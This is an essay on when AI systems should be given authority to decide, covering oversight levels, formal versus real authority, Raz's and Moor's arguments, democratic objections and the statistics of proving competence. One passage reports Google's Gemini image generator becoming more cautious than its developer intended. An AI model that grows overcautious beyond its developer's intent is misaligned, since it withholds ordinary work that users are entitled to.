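# Criteria for granting autonomous decision authority to AI systems

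## What it means to give an AI system authority to decide

Decision authority is permission, recognised by those entitled to give it, to settle a matter without someone else's approval. Adults hold it over most of their own affairs, judges over the cases before them, and company directors over much of a company's business. Software has made small decisions for decades, mostly without dispute. Navigation programs pick routes, and fraud filters block cards. AI agents can make a wider range of decisions. An agent is a program built around a language model that can carry out a task in several steps by operating other software. A shop can now have one read a complaint, look up the order, judge whether the customer is right, and issue a refund. Whether the shop should let it do all of that without a person's approval depends on which properties of the system, or of the arrangements around it, count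 for or against handing over the decision. People disagree about those properties, and some of the disagreement comes from failing to make a few distinctions.

### Ability and authority

In *Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?* (1979), the philosopher James Moor pointed out that many people may have the ability to make the decisions of a United States president, but only one person at a time has the power to make them, and that power comes from an election under the Constitution. What Moor called power is decision authority. The ability to decide is the capacity to weigh options and select one, with or without permission. A system can have either without the other. It might judge refund claims better than anyone in a shop and still have no authority over refunds, or the shop might let it pay out claims even though it judges them poorly.

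*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines an agent's autonomy as the extent to which its developers designed it to operate without user involvement, and treats this as a choice separate from what the agent can do. A very capable agent has low autonomy if it must consult its user before every action, while a much weaker one can run unattended if the task is simple and well defined.

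For questions about authority, it is enough that a computer decides in the functional sense, since a refund paid on a program's selection is paid whatever did or did not go on inside the program. Moor answered three versions of the old objection that computers never really decide anything. The first allows that computers decide in the narrow sense of arriving at a selection, as when someone picks a card for a card trick, but denies that they decide in the broad sense, which includes investigating and evaluating the options first. Moor replied with Arthur Samuel's checkers program, which looked a few moves ahead, scored the resulting positions with a formula, adjusted the formula's weights over many games, and eventually beat a human champion. A person could choose moves by the same formula, only more slowly, and nobody would deny that the person was deciding. The second version says that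 deciding must be conscious, to which Moor replied that drivers make complex decisions in heavy traffic while thinking about something else. This reply is weaker than the first, because it shows only that a conscious being can make some decisions without awareness, not that a thing with no awareness at all can make them. The third version says that people merely use computers to decide, but voters also use a president to decide, and the president still decides. Moor thought the word "decide" worth insisting on because delegating the power to decide means delegating control.

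### From advice to final decision

Suppose a customer writes that a kettle arrived cracked and asks for her £40 back. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* gives refund approval as an example of work suited to agents, because it calls for judgement and has exceptions that fixed rules handle badly. The shop can divide the work between an AI system and a clerk in four main ways.

| Arrangement | What the system does | What the clerk does |
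|---|---|---|
| Advice | Recommends paying, with reasons | Decides whether to pay |
| Human approval | Concludes that a refund is due and prepares the payment | Approves or rejects it before any money moves |
| Human override | Pays the refund | Can stop or reverse the payment, but need not look |
| Final decision | Pays or refuses, and the answer stands | At most reads the record afterwards |

Decision authority begins in the third row. Under human approval, the system already exercises the ability to decide. OpenAI's developer documentation page *Guardrails and human review* gives the example of an agent that cancels orders. The model can decide that a cancellation is needed, but the run pauses until a person approves or rejects it. Moving from approval to override matters because it changes what happens when the clerk does nothing. If she is at lunch, the refund for the kettle waits under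 approval but goes out under override. Even in the last row, the system's decision is final only within the shop, since the customer can still take a refusal to court.

Specialists often speak of a person "in", "on" or "off" the loop, which correspond roughly to approval, override and final decision. These labels appear among the oversight levels reviewed in *Measuring AI agent autonomy* (2025). *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces finer scales back to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for the remote operation of undersea vehicles. It adopts the five levels of Feng and colleagues, each named after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver, observer. At the approver level, the agent involves the user only in risk situations specified beforehand. In the shop example, such an agent has authority over the £40 kettle but needs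 approval for the £2,000 sofa.

These scales measure how much a person takes part, not whether anyone gave permission. An agent that starts paying refunds because somebody misconfigured its account would rank high on autonomy but have no authority.

### What a grant specifies

Asking whether an AI system has authority is usually too coarse, because a grant of authority has a scope, meaning the matters it covers. In *When Should Machines Make Decisions?* (2017), an article on the principle that people should choose how and whether to delegate decisions to AI, Ariel Conn observed that most of us let software choose the route but would not want the car to choose the destination. Scope can also vary by the kind of act. *An Autonomy Aware Metamodel for Human AI Collaboration in Software Engineering* (2026) separates authority to carry out a task, to break it into parts, to start one unasked, and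 to change the terms of the collaboration itself. At its "ProactiveActor" level, an AI system has the first three but not the last, and critical decisions still require a person. The same system may be at different levels for different tasks.

Nobody can spell out the full scope of the authority they delegate. The psychologist Joshua Greene asked Conn, "how do you delegate anything without delegating everything?" An employer who tells an employee to solve a problem does not add that he must not break the law or spend all the company's money on it, because the employee already knows. Whoever grants authority to a system that can behave flexibly must find out whether it will keep within such unstated limits.

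Grants also differ in duration. *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of a military commander, who may give orders to a soldier on active duty but has no say over the soldier's time off. Similarly, a shop might let the system settle claims only during the Christmas rush.

Revocability covers both the power to reverse a single decision and the power to withdraw the authority to make the next one. The shop might forbid clerks to reverse individual refunds and still be free to switch the system off tomorrow. Some authority cannot be withdrawn in this way. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997), the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole allow for a contract that gives an employee an irrevocable right to make a particular decision. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) argues that delegating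 to AI does not by itself mean a permanent loss of human control, since people may keep effective decision rights, ways of replacing the system, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. A right that exists on paper may not be effective, because a shop that has dismissed everyone who knew how to handle a claim will find it hard to withdraw the system's authority in practice.

Grants of authority also differ in whose affairs the decision concerns. A traveller who lets the car choose the route is delegating a decision about her own trip. When a bank lets a program refuse loans, the decisions affect strangers, who agreed to nothing and may never learn of it. The refund lies in between, because the money is the shop's but the claim is the customer's. A person can take a foolish risk with her own affairs without wronging anyone, but someone who delegates decisions about other people does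 not have that excuse, so the bank needs more justification than the traveller.

All these grants resemble an office, whose holder decides specified matters on behalf of other people, within limits and for purposes that those people set. A vote is different because a voter doesn't decide the outcome alone, may vote in her own interest, and owes nobody an explanation. Company law has both. Directors have wide powers over the business, as Aghion and Tirole note, while shareholders decide only certain issues, such as a merger, a change to the company's charter or the election of directors. An argument for giving an AI system one of these need not support giving it the other. For example, skill is a much more obvious reason to give someone an office than a vote, since most democracies give the vote to skilled and unskilled people alike.

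### Formal and informal authority

So far authority has meant something that one party knowingly gives to another. Control over decisions can also move without any grant. Aghion and Tirole call the right to decide formal authority and effective control over decisions real authority, and their model shows how the two separate. A superior and a subordinate each try to learn which of several projects is worth doing. The superior succeeds with probability *E* and the subordinate with probability *e*. If she is informed, she picks the project she likes best. If only he is informed, she approves whatever he proposes, because she would probably do worse by choosing blindly. Her expected gain, before the cost of her own effort, is

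*EB* + (1 − *E*)*eαB*,

where *B* is her profit from her preferred project and *α*, which is at most 1, is the fraction of that profit she can expect from his. The second term is the territory in which he has real authority, and it covers a share (1 − *E*)*e* of all cases.

A clerk and a refund system can fill those roles. If the clerk properly examines one claim in ten and the system reaches an answer in nine out of ten, the system has real authority over 81 per cent of claims, although the clerk approves every payment. This can happen even if the clerk isn't lazy, because Aghion and Tirole list overload and urgency among the factors that increase a subordinate's real authority, and a queue of claims creates both. Their subordinate is a person with private interests, which a refund system may lack, but rubber-stamping requires only that one side has more information than the other.

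Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020), in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, adapted the model to an employer who must let either an employee or an AI make the final decision, and examined how that choice affects the employee's effort. Let *E* now be the probability that the AI finds the employer's best option, *b* the employee's benefit from the option he prefers, and *β* the fraction of that benefit he gets when the AI's choice goes through. If the employee decides, an additional unit of success in finding things out is worth (1 − *Eβ*)*b* to him. If the AI decides, it is worth only (1 − *E*)*b*, because his findings matter only when the AI has found nothing. With *E* at 0.9 and *β* at 0.5, the two values are 0.55*b* and 0.1*b*. The employee is therefore tempted to "fall asleep at the wheel" when the AI decides, and a better AI reduces his incentive to make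 an effort under either arrangement. The analysis is theoretical, with no data, and assumes that the employee works only for what he gains from the outcome. It still gives a reason to doubt that a person kept on as a safeguard will continue to check as carefully as before.

Earp and colleagues describe a further step, in which people come to feel that they ought to defer. They imagine an AI teacher that explains well, notices confusion and sets good homework. When it tells the class to stop talking, pupils, parents and school administrators may come to regard the instruction as binding in itself, rather than as a message from a person in charge. Earp and colleagues call this informal authority, and it arises when people perceive the system as competent, whether or not it is. They leave open whether an AI system could ever have true authority over people. If true authority requires moral responsibility,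 the AI teacher is like a small child giving orders to her older siblings, who may play along but have no obligation to obey. Decision authority need not include authority over people, since permission to settle refund claims does not let a system give anyone orders. A system that does give people orders, as a teacher or a supervisor does, needs further justification.

### Criteria, thresholds and proxies

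A criterion is a property that people cite as a reason for or against granting decision authority. A threshold is the level of that property at which they grant it. For the refund system, the criterion might be accuracy in telling good claims from bad, and the threshold might be agreement with experienced staff on 98 per cent of past claims. The property that matters is often hard to observe, so people use a proxy, an easily observed fact that stands in for it. Electoral law, for example, uses age as a proxy for judgement. In the shop, "six months in use without a complaint" would be a proxy, but a poor one if customers with rejected claims tend to give up quietly. Two people can accept the same criterion but disagree about the threshold, or agree on both but distrust the proxy.

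Most proposed criteria belong to one of three families:

- Competence: authority should go to a decider that decides well in the domain in question, reliably and under real conditions.
- A stake in the outcome: authority should go to a decider that itself stands to gain or lose by what it decides.
- Accountability: authority should go only where someone must explain the decision, can face sanctions for it and must repair the harm.

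The Integrity Institute's *Claude's AI Constitution Series* criticises the document in which the company Anthropic sets out how its AI model Claude should behave. That document compares Claude's discretion to that of a senior professional. The Institute replies that people trust senior professionals with discretion for three reasons: they are skilled, they can lose their licence or job or face a lawsuit, and they personally bear the consequences of their judgement. It argues that Claude receives the discretion without the structures that would justify it. The Institute treats bearing the consequences as part of accountability, but someone can bear the consequences without being accountable to anyone. For example, an investor who loses her own money on a bad decision may not have to answer to anybody for it.

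A decider's personal stake is what it may gain or lose, whereas "the stakes" ordinarily means how much harm a wrong decision could do to anyone and how hard it would be to undo. Software that controls a power station could do enormous harm but has no evident personal stake in its decisions, while a clerk on commission has a personal stake in a £40 refund that hardly matters to anyone else. For AI systems, Earp and colleagues also distinguish interests based on welfare, which they assume current systems lack, from goals that a developer has programmed in. An AI supervisor built to raise productivity has a stake in productivity only in the sense that it was programmed with that goal, which reflects the employer's own stake.

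## Whether deciding better gives a right to decide

Competence is the criterion that people usually reach for first, and the argument behind it is short:

1. Authority over a matter should go to whoever would best serve the reasons and goals of the people concerned.
2. On some matters, an AI system may serve them best.
3. An AI system may therefore hold authority over those matters.

The second premise is a question of fact. Moor held in 1979 that only evidence can show how good a computer is at a given intellectual task, and that for most kinds of decision nobody yet knew whether computers would ever match people. He distrusted attempts to settle the matter in advance, such as arguments from the proof that no computer can work out for every possible program whether it will eventually stop. Moor pointed out that people seem to have the same limitation, and that computers would probably do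 better at the task. Establishing that a particular system decides well is a separate problem. Even if someone solved it, the first premise would remain in dispute, because it makes authority depend entirely on how well the decider serves people's ends.

### Raz's test and the hospital beds

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz gave the first premise its best-known form, the normal justification thesis, in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). According to this thesis, the normal way to show that one person has authority over another is to show that the other would probably comply better with the reasons that already apply to him by accepting her directives as binding and trying to follow them than by trying to follow those reasons directly. He has these reasons before anybody gives him an order, and he may be unaware of some of them. A driver has a reason to avoid a flooded bridge even if she hasn't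 heard about the flood.

Raz also required that the matter be one on which it is better to conform to the right reasons than to decide for oneself. *The Service Conception*, a commentary on his theory, calls this the "independence condition". For example, a niece's marriage is hers to decide even if her aunt is a better judge of husbands. Raz revised and defended his account in *The Problem of Authority* (2006), where he admitted that it relies on very few ideas.

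Accepting a directive as binding is different from taking advice. Himma explains in *Just cause you're smarter than me doesn't give you a right* that, on Raz's view, an authority's decision replaces the reasons behind it instead of being weighed alongside them.

Suppose a hospital has an AI system that can allocate intensive-care beds. The managers who now do this weigh three reasons: how ill each patient is, how much intensive care would help, and how many emergencies are likely that night. A panel reviews 100 difficult cases and finds that managers deciding alone choose well in 80 of them and the system in 90. When managers treat the system's choice as advice, they overrule it 15 times, 4 times rightly and 11 times wrongly, so they choose well in 90 + 4 − 11 = 83 cases. They would do better to treat the system's allocations as binding. On these invented figures, the system passes Raz's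 test with respect to the managers. The figures also help explain why Raz wanted a directive to replace the underlying reasons, since a manager who keeps reweighing those reasons brings back most of the errors that the system avoids.

The managers' decisions easily meet the independence condition, because the managers hold their job for the patients' sake and lose nothing important if someone else does it better. Some patients' decisions do not meet it. A man with a terminal illness may have to choose whether to spend his last weeks in intensive care or at home. He has a strong claim to make that choice himself, even if the system could predict better than he can which option he would regret. Together, Raz's conditions would let the hospital give the system authority to decide who gets a bed, but not whether a patient should want one.

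Authority of this kind also varies from person to person. A burns specialist who outperforms the system on burns patients has no reason to defer to it on those cases, unless making an exception for every specialist would disrupt the allocation of the other beds.

### Three rules that Moor rejected

Moor came to a similar view by looking for a rule that would bar computers from some decisions even if they could make them competently. He tried three and found a counterexample to each.

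Moor considered a rule that computers should never make decisions that people want to make. People enjoy running their own lives, and a computer that told someone which shoe to put on first would make her life worse even if it chose well. But people might also want to keep making medical decisions after a computer had become far better at them. Moor thought there was a powerful moral argument for letting the computer decide if this would save many lives and prevent much suffering.

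He also rejected the rule that computers should never make decisions that people make more competently. Some factory work and long space journeys are so boring, slow or dangerous that it would be better to accept somewhat worse decisions to spare people the experience. Arthur Kuflik agreed in *Computers in control* (1999), as long as mistakes would not seriously affect anyone's life or health. So even on an instrumental view, the better decider does not always have the stronger claim, because the people concerned have goals besides good decisions.

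Moor thought the most reasonable of the three rules was that computers should never make decisions that people cannot override. But he imagined a world in which human drivers kill tens of thousands of people, computers drive far more safely, and accidents soar whenever a person takes over from the computer. In that world, it would be better to make taking over practically impossible.

Kuflik replied that a computer can be more reliable overall without being more reliable in every situation that people can recognise. An autopilot may fly better than any pilot and still, on a rare occasion, head straight for a mountain. It would be foolish not to intervene then just because the autopilot has the better record. Kuflik therefore distinguished an unlimited freedom to override, which a bored pilot might use to try to save fuel, from an override that trained people may use only in clearly defined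 emergencies. In the hospital, managers might have permission to step in only when the system does something glaringly wrong, such as holding a bed for a patient who has died. If the four cases they rightly corrected were all like that and they left the other eleven alone, their score would rise to 94.

Kuflik accepted that in rare cases even an emergency override might be inadvisable, but he would not give up "background oversight", the power to review a system's performance from time to time and to revise or revoke its role. He compared it to a sensible patient who defers to a good doctor but stops when the doctor turns up drunk and prescribes something bizarre. Kuflik doubted that he and Moor really disagreed, since Moor also held that people have a continuing responsibility to ask how competent a computer is and why it should decide. Kuflik seems right, because Moor's driving example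 gives a reason to forbid people to reverse single decisions, but not to forbid them to withdraw the computer's authority altogether.

### Whether computers can avoid ranking values

Moor would prohibit computers from making only one kind of decision, about what our basic goals and values should be and what priority each should have. His examples of basic values were human life and happiness, the reduction of suffering, and the search for truth. People judge everything else by these values, so they have no further standard for judging a change to them. He wanted to rule out a computer that promoted the welfare of computers at the expense of people, or one that came to treat inconsistency as a sign of good reasoning. He thought the prohibition would exclude very little, since people rarely change their basic values.

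People rank values far more often than they change them. The Sentencing Act 2020 gives courts in England and Wales five unranked purposes for sentencing adults: punishment, the reduction of crime, rehabilitation, protection of the public, and reparation. A judge sentencing a burglar with a drug habit has to decide whether rehabilitation matters more than punishment in that case, and another judge could reasonably decide differently. Similarly, if one patient is closest to death and another would gain more years of life, medical data cannot settle which of them should have the last hospital bed.

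If Moor's limit is read strictly, it would keep computers out of sentencing, bed allocation and much else that he was prepared to let them do. He thought it at least conceivable that a computer could become as good as human experts at judicial decisions. On a looser reading, the limit only stops computers from changing society's general priorities, so they could still do nearly all of the ranking that affects particular people.

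Kuflik distinguishes between fundamental and implementational decisions. In his view, the people who design and program a computer make the fundamental decisions about which factors count, and the computer implements them. Kuflik reports Moor's objection that a computer can evolve beyond its original program, so the original human decisions may have little bearing on what it does now. Kuflik answered that the people who made it capable of evolving still bear the ultimate responsibility. He may be right, but people can be responsible for a ranking they did not make.

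In *Bearing the Moral Weight* (2026), the philosopher Christine Susienka describes a case in which an AI system's behaviour differed from what its developer intended. In February 2024 Google released an image generator, part of its Gemini model, with hidden instructions that favoured diversity. When users asked for German soldiers in 1943 uniforms, it produced a racially diverse group. A Google executive explained that the company's tuning had failed to allow for cases that should clearly not show a range of people, and that the model had also become more cautious than Google intended. Google had chosen to promote diversity but, by its own account, had not meant to put it above historical accuracy in a case like this.

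Moor's limit is more useful as a question about how much of the ranking the instructions leave to the system. "Give the bed to the patient whose chance of survival it would raise most, and break ties by waiting time" leaves little. "Use the beds to do the most good" leaves nearly all of it, since the system must work out what counts as good and how much each good counts. A hospital that wants people to keep control of its priorities has to write instructions more like the first, and have the system send back cases they do not cover.

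### When a correct decision is not enough

The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum rejected the first premise in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976). In a passage that Moor quotes, he granted that computers can make judicial decisions and psychiatric judgements, and may get some of them right. But he wrote that they ought not to be given such tasks, because they decide "always and necessarily on bases no human being should be willing to accept". He regarded a computer as an outsider to human affairs, much as a person may be an outsider to another culture.

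Moor replied that Weizenbaum had confused a lack of information with a lack of competence. A visiting doctor may treat an illness better than anyone in the community, and a computer that will never have an infection may still be good at choosing antibiotics. Moor also found the word "bases" unclear. If Weizenbaum meant the computer's internal workings, they need not resemble human thought as long as they reliably produce good decisions. If he meant the reasons the computer could give, people would have to read them before rejecting them. A computer might conceivably support a criminal sentence with detailed precedents and a superb theory of justice.

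This answers Weizenbaum's claim about bases but leaves open a simpler claim, that some people have a right to a decision by a human being however good the alternative is. Susienka defends a version of this claim. She supposes, for the sake of argument, that an AI system is accurate and unbiased and always agrees with human experts. Even then, she argues, a judge who merely passes on the system's sentence, or a doctor who merely passes on its treatment decision, denies the other person what she calls recognition respect, the respect due to anyone simply as a human moral agent. In her view, this respect requires somebody to "bear the moral weight" of the decision by understanding what it will do to the person's life and endorsing it as their own. She argues that an AI system cannot do this because it has no self-consciousness or emotions and does not share human vulnerability. She also objects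 to decisions that rest on statistics about groups, because she thinks each person deserves a judgment about their own case.

Susienka thinks people who hand over such decisions harm themselves too. A judge who has to impose a sentence in person is more likely to keep asking whether the law behind it is good. If AI systems take over the task, judges and citizens may lose the habit of asking.

Susienka's case is strongest when the AI system and the judge would reach the same result, because the only drawback of a human decision is then the extra time and money. The instrumental argument, though, is about cases in which the system decides better. A patient who dies because a compassionate doctor chose the wrong treatment has received recognition, but she might well have preferred the right treatment. If the right to a human decision exists for her benefit, it's hard to see why she could not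 waive it. Susienka claims only that such a right exists in at least some grave cases, and she wants public debate to settle which ones. Her reasoning also depends heavily on existing relationships, such as those between doctors and their patients, and a bed manager may never meet the people on the list.

One compromise is for a doctor to examine the system's recommendation, come to agree with it, and explain it to the patient herself. Susienka doubts that this would work for long, because psychological and institutional pressure would discourage people from disagreeing with the system. The earlier analysis by Athey and colleagues gives this doubt some support, since an employee whose findings rarely affect the outcome has little reason to investigate. But this is an objection to careless endorsement, and a hospital could give its doctors the time and incentive to examine recommendations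 carefully.

### Choices that lose their point

A different kind of loss occurs when the value of a choice lies in making it. Kuflik imagines a service named Gift-Perfect, which stores information about the people its user loves. When she types "birthday gift for Mom", it works out what would make her mother happy, orders it and pays from her account. Its presents may be better than the ones she would have picked, but her mother learns nothing from them about how she feels, because she has put no thought into them. Effort alone would not be enough, since someone who works hard to find his mother a present that he would like himself has not thought about what she would like. Crosswords are a simpler case, since a computer can finish one faster, but people do crosswords for the sake of solving them.

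Kuflik relates these examples to the "experience machine" thought experiment, in which a machine would fill a person's life with satisfying experiences that are not real. People who find that prospect disturbing care about doing things and being in touch with other people, as well as about how their lives feel. He concludes that there is some limit to how much of a person's life another human being or a machine can live for them.

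Defenders of the instrumental argument can accept nearly all of this. Gift-Perfect poorly serves someone whose goal is to show affection, however well it chooses, and Raz's independence condition already covers matters that people do better to decide for themselves. The examples therefore limit the argument's scope, mainly by excluding decisions about a person's own life and relationships. They have little force against an AI system that allocates beds or settles refund claims, because those tasks are done for their results. Some doctors and judges find meaning in deciding, but their patients and defendants shouldn't have to accept worse decisions to preserve that meaning.

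### Experts and bosses

The political philosopher David Estlund would deny that an AI system has authority just because it decides better, even if nothing of value would be lost if it took over. In *Democratic Authority* (2008), he gave the name "expert/boss fallacy" to the inference from knowing best to having the right to rule. A nutritionist may know exactly what her neighbour should eat, but she has no right to decide what he eats. In politics, people also disagree about who the experts are. Estlund held that nobody has authority over others without a justification acceptable from every reasonable point of view, and any proposed ranking of people by political wisdom will meet reasonable objections.

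Darwall (2011) makes a related objection to Raz in *Authority, Accountability, and Preemption*, arguing that better compliance is the wrong kind of reason for authority. A man might save more for his retirement by treating his financial adviser's instructions as orders. That is a good reason for him to follow them, but it does not mean that he owes her obedience or that she may hold him to account if he ignores them. Similarly, the bed managers have a reason to follow the system's direction because they score better under it. If they also have a duty to follow it, that duty seems to come from the hospital that employs them.

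This suggests how a supporter of competence can reply to Estlund, whose objection is aimed at those who claim a right to rule because they know best. The bed system's authority comes instead from the hospital, which already has authority over its beds and delegates part of it because the system allocates them well. Surgeons and judges get their powers in much the same way, by being appointed to positions that their skill makes them suitable for. So deciding better doesn't give anyone a right to decide, but it does give whoever already holds that right a reason to delegate it.

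The reply moves the difficulty to the hospital, which can delegate only the authority it has. A patient may ask what entitles the hospital to let a machine decide about her, and the machine's accuracy is only part of the answer. On Estlund's own theory, democracy has authority partly because it tends to make better decisions than a random procedure would, and partly because people who disagree about much else can all accept that justification. A public hospital would likewise need evidence that its system decides well and a justification for using it that patients with different outlooks could accept.

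Kuflik traces the mistake back at least as far as Plato's *Republic*, in which philosophers rule because they know best. As an extreme case, he imagines machines that are people's moral superiors and unfailingly do what is just and kind. People might step aside altogether or become the machines' faithful servants. Kuflik doubts that either response fits what morality is about. He suggests that a decent person's task may be to lead her own life honestly, justly and kindly, and to encourage others to do the same, which even a perfect machine could not do for her.

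### Procedures that people value for their own sake

The instrumental argument fits voting especially badly. *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy* (Lazar and Manuali, 2024) reviews experiments that use large language models in collective decisions. In one, researchers used survey data from Brazil's 2022 election to train models to predict individuals' political preferences, so that a model could eventually stand in for each voter. In another, called Generative Social Choice, GPT-4 wrote statements meant to represent the range of opinion in a group. On abortion policy, 84 per cent of participants said that the statement assigned to them captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally".

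Lazar and Manuali argue that even if such predictions became perfect, a democracy that relied on them would lose things that matter apart from the quality of its decisions. Democratic procedures affirm that citizens are equals by giving each the same right to contribute. They also let citizens authorise the people who act for them, hold those people accountable, and take part in political life, which many philosophers regard as part of living well. A citizen whose model votes for her does not take part herself. The model's predictions are also based on her survey answers, and she might have changed her mind since then after arguing with someone who disagreed.

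Lazar and Manuali also raise a more practical worry. People who lose a majority vote can see how the procedure produced the result, which gives them some reason to accept it. If a language model combines everyone's opinions into a policy, the losers cannot inspect or repeat the steps, or rule out that someone tampered with the model. This worry is more about the model's opacity than the intrinsic value of voting, so better technology might reduce it, although Lazar and Manuali suspect that such models may never be transparent enough.

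Critics of Raz have made a parallel point without discussing computers. Rondel (2012), in *Raz on Authority and Democracy*, argues that Raz's account cannot explain why democratic decisions might give people moral reasons to comply apart from the decisions' usefulness. *Legitimacy Democracy and Razian Authority* argues that the normal justification thesis is an inadequate test of political legitimacy. A defender of Raz could appeal to the independence condition and say that it is better for a people to govern itself than to have the best possible laws, but then competence would no longer determine who should make the laws.

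The democratic objection is stronger for some decisions than for others. Lazar and Manuali themselves say that equality and authorisation matter much more when the state uses its coercive power than when a group chooses conversational norms for a chatbot. They are open to using language models to summarise responses to public consultations, if the summaries become reliable enough, and to help citizens find information and talk to one another. Citizens don't vote on which patient gets a hospital's last bed, so an AI system that allocates it takes no vote away from them. They have a better claim to decide, directly or through representatives, whether public hospitals should put the sickest patients first or those who would benefit most. Moor also wanted people to set priorities of this sort.

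### Deciding for the right reasons

Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser raised a further objection in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons* (2015), an article about weapons that select and attack targets on their own. They imagine a racist who joins the army in a just war because it will let him kill members of an ethnic group he hates. He obeys the rules of war and kills only legitimate targets. Even so, something seems wrong with his killings, and with sending him if a better-motivated soldier is available. Purves and his colleagues conclude that when the decision is whether to kill, it matters that the decider acts for the right reasons.

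Purves and his colleagues hold that an autonomous weapon cannot respond to moral reasons at all. In a passage that Susienka quotes, they say that moral judgement requires at least one of several abilities, including moral imagination, the ability to perceive certain facts as moral considerations, and the ability to adjust one's principles and one's judgements about cases until they fit together. They hold that machines cannot have any of these abilities, even in principle. This claim about the nature of minds is harder to assess now that language models can name the moral considerations in a case and change their answer when those considerations change. Purves and his colleagues could reply that producing the right words is different from being moved by the reasons.

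The racist soldier is an imperfect comparison, since he has vile reasons and a machine may have none. Purves and his colleagues also describe a sociopath who is indifferent to the harm he does, which is a closer comparison. But many things that kill have no reasons, including missiles, and people usually look at the reasons of whoever launched them. A commander who deploys an autonomous weapon to stop an invasion may have excellent reasons. However, her reasons concern the mission, while the weapon selects the particular person who dies, and she may know nothing about him.

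The objection also does not show that motives matter more than results. If autonomous weapons would kill half as many bystanders as soldiers with good motives would, the bystanders would have a strong complaint against a commander who sent the soldiers. Motives also seem to matter more for some decisions than for others. Punishment expresses a judgement about the person punished, so a defendant can reasonably care whether whoever sentenced him was motivated by what he did. A patient who gets the last intensive-care bed has less reason to care about the manager's motives, provided the bed went to the right person.

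## How an AI system's competence could be shown

A shop that wants an AI system to settle refund claims, or a hospital that wants one to allocate beds, needs evidence that this particular system decides well. Moor thought such evidence comes mainly from a computer's record of decisions and the justifications it gives for them. The value of each depends on how clearly people can tell a right decision from a wrong one.

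### Records and justifications

When the standards for judging decisions are fuzzier, a record establishes less about competence and more depends on the justifications. Betting on horses has clear standards, because the horse either wins or doesn't, so a bettor's record matters far more than his explanations. Choosing a career has fuzzy standards, since many choices are hard to call correct or incorrect even years later. In Moor's example of a professor who grades essays, nobody can count the correct and incorrect grades, but a colleague can read the reasons for each one and judge whether they are sound. Justifications also matter under clear standards when there is no record, or none that people trust.

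Samuel's checkers program, one of Moor's historical examples, could be judged by clear standards because a series of moves either leads to a win or does not. Moor was impressed that it beat a human champion, but still thought it would need a substantial record against a variety of opponents to establish its competence.

MYCIN, an experimental medical program of the 1970s, was judged by less clear standards. It advised doctors on antibiotics for hospital patients with bacterial infections, often before anyone had identified the bacteria for certain. It requested laboratory results, the site of the infection, allergies, and kidney and liver function, then applied more than 200 rules, each pairing a set of conditions with a conclusion or an action. The rules also let it explain why it needed a piece of information and how it had reached a conclusion, so a doctor could check its advice without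 knowing its overall record. In a preliminary evaluation, experts found its recommended therapy acceptable in 75 per cent of cases. Experts disagreed about the correct therapy in some cases, so the figure does not mean that MYCIN was right 75 per cent of the time. Interpreting it would also require knowing how often the experts accepted one another's advice.

Moor regarded a program's internal workings as further evidence of its competence, useful but not essential in principle. People judge each other competent without examining each other's brains. But a program that performs well in general may contain faults that its record has not yet exposed. MYCIN's designers could read its rules one by one, whereas a language model's behaviour depends on billions of learned numbers that nobody can read in that way, so its evaluators have to rely more on performance.

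Moor also gave a reason to collect the evidence in the exact domain where the system will decide. The program DENDRAL matched the best human experts at identifying the structure of certain families of molecules from laboratory data, but in most of the rest of chemistry, computers were then no better than novices at choosing hypotheses. People can also misdescribe what a computer has done. Moor imagined a company spokesman announcing that a computer had decided on a 20 per cent layoff, when it had only identified the 20 per cent of staff with the shortest service.

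### What a clean record proves

Suppose the refund system settles 100 claims and a careful check finds no mistakes. That sounds impressive, but a system that gets 2 per cent of claims wrong would still have a 13 per cent chance of a clean run of that length. If a system fails with probability *p* on each trial, independently of the others, the chance of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below *p*, the run must be long enough to bring this chance down to 5 per cent:

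(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *n* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*) ≈ 3/*p*.

The approximation works because ln 0.05 is almost exactly −3 and, for small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*. The shop therefore needs about 300 claims handled without a mistake to show a failure rate below 1 per cent, and about 3,000 to show one below 0.1 per cent. If the system makes one mistake, the requirement rises to about 4.7/*p*, or about 470 claims for the 1 per cent level.

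For rare disasters, the amount of testing required becomes impractical. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, applied the same formula to self-driving cars. In 2013 the United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven. Dividing 3 by that rate gives about 275 million miles, the distance self-driving cars would have to cover without a death to show that they are at least as safe as human drivers. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover it.

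That is the best case, since it assumes that nobody dies. Kalra and Paddock also asked what it would take to estimate the death rate to within 20 per cent, if it were about the same as for human drivers. The test would have to continue until about 96 people had died, which would take roughly 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet. Injuries are about 70 times as frequent as deaths, so about 4 million miles without an injury would be enough to show that the cars match the human injury rate. They concluded that test-driving alone could not demonstrate safety from fatal crashes before the cars went on sale.

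A track record can justify authority over frequent, minor decisions long before it can justify authority over rare, grave ones. A busy shop may collect 300 checked claims in a week. If a power station faces a certain kind of emergency once a year, collecting 300 cases would take 300 years, so the evidence will have to come from simulations, tests of the system's parts, or how the system handles lesser faults.

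The formula also assumes that the trials resemble the cases the system will face later, that someone would notice a failure, and that the system stays the same. The trials stop resembling later cases if customers learn which stories get refunds and start telling them. The system changes whenever the developer replaces the underlying model, and strictly speaking, the shop should then restart its count.

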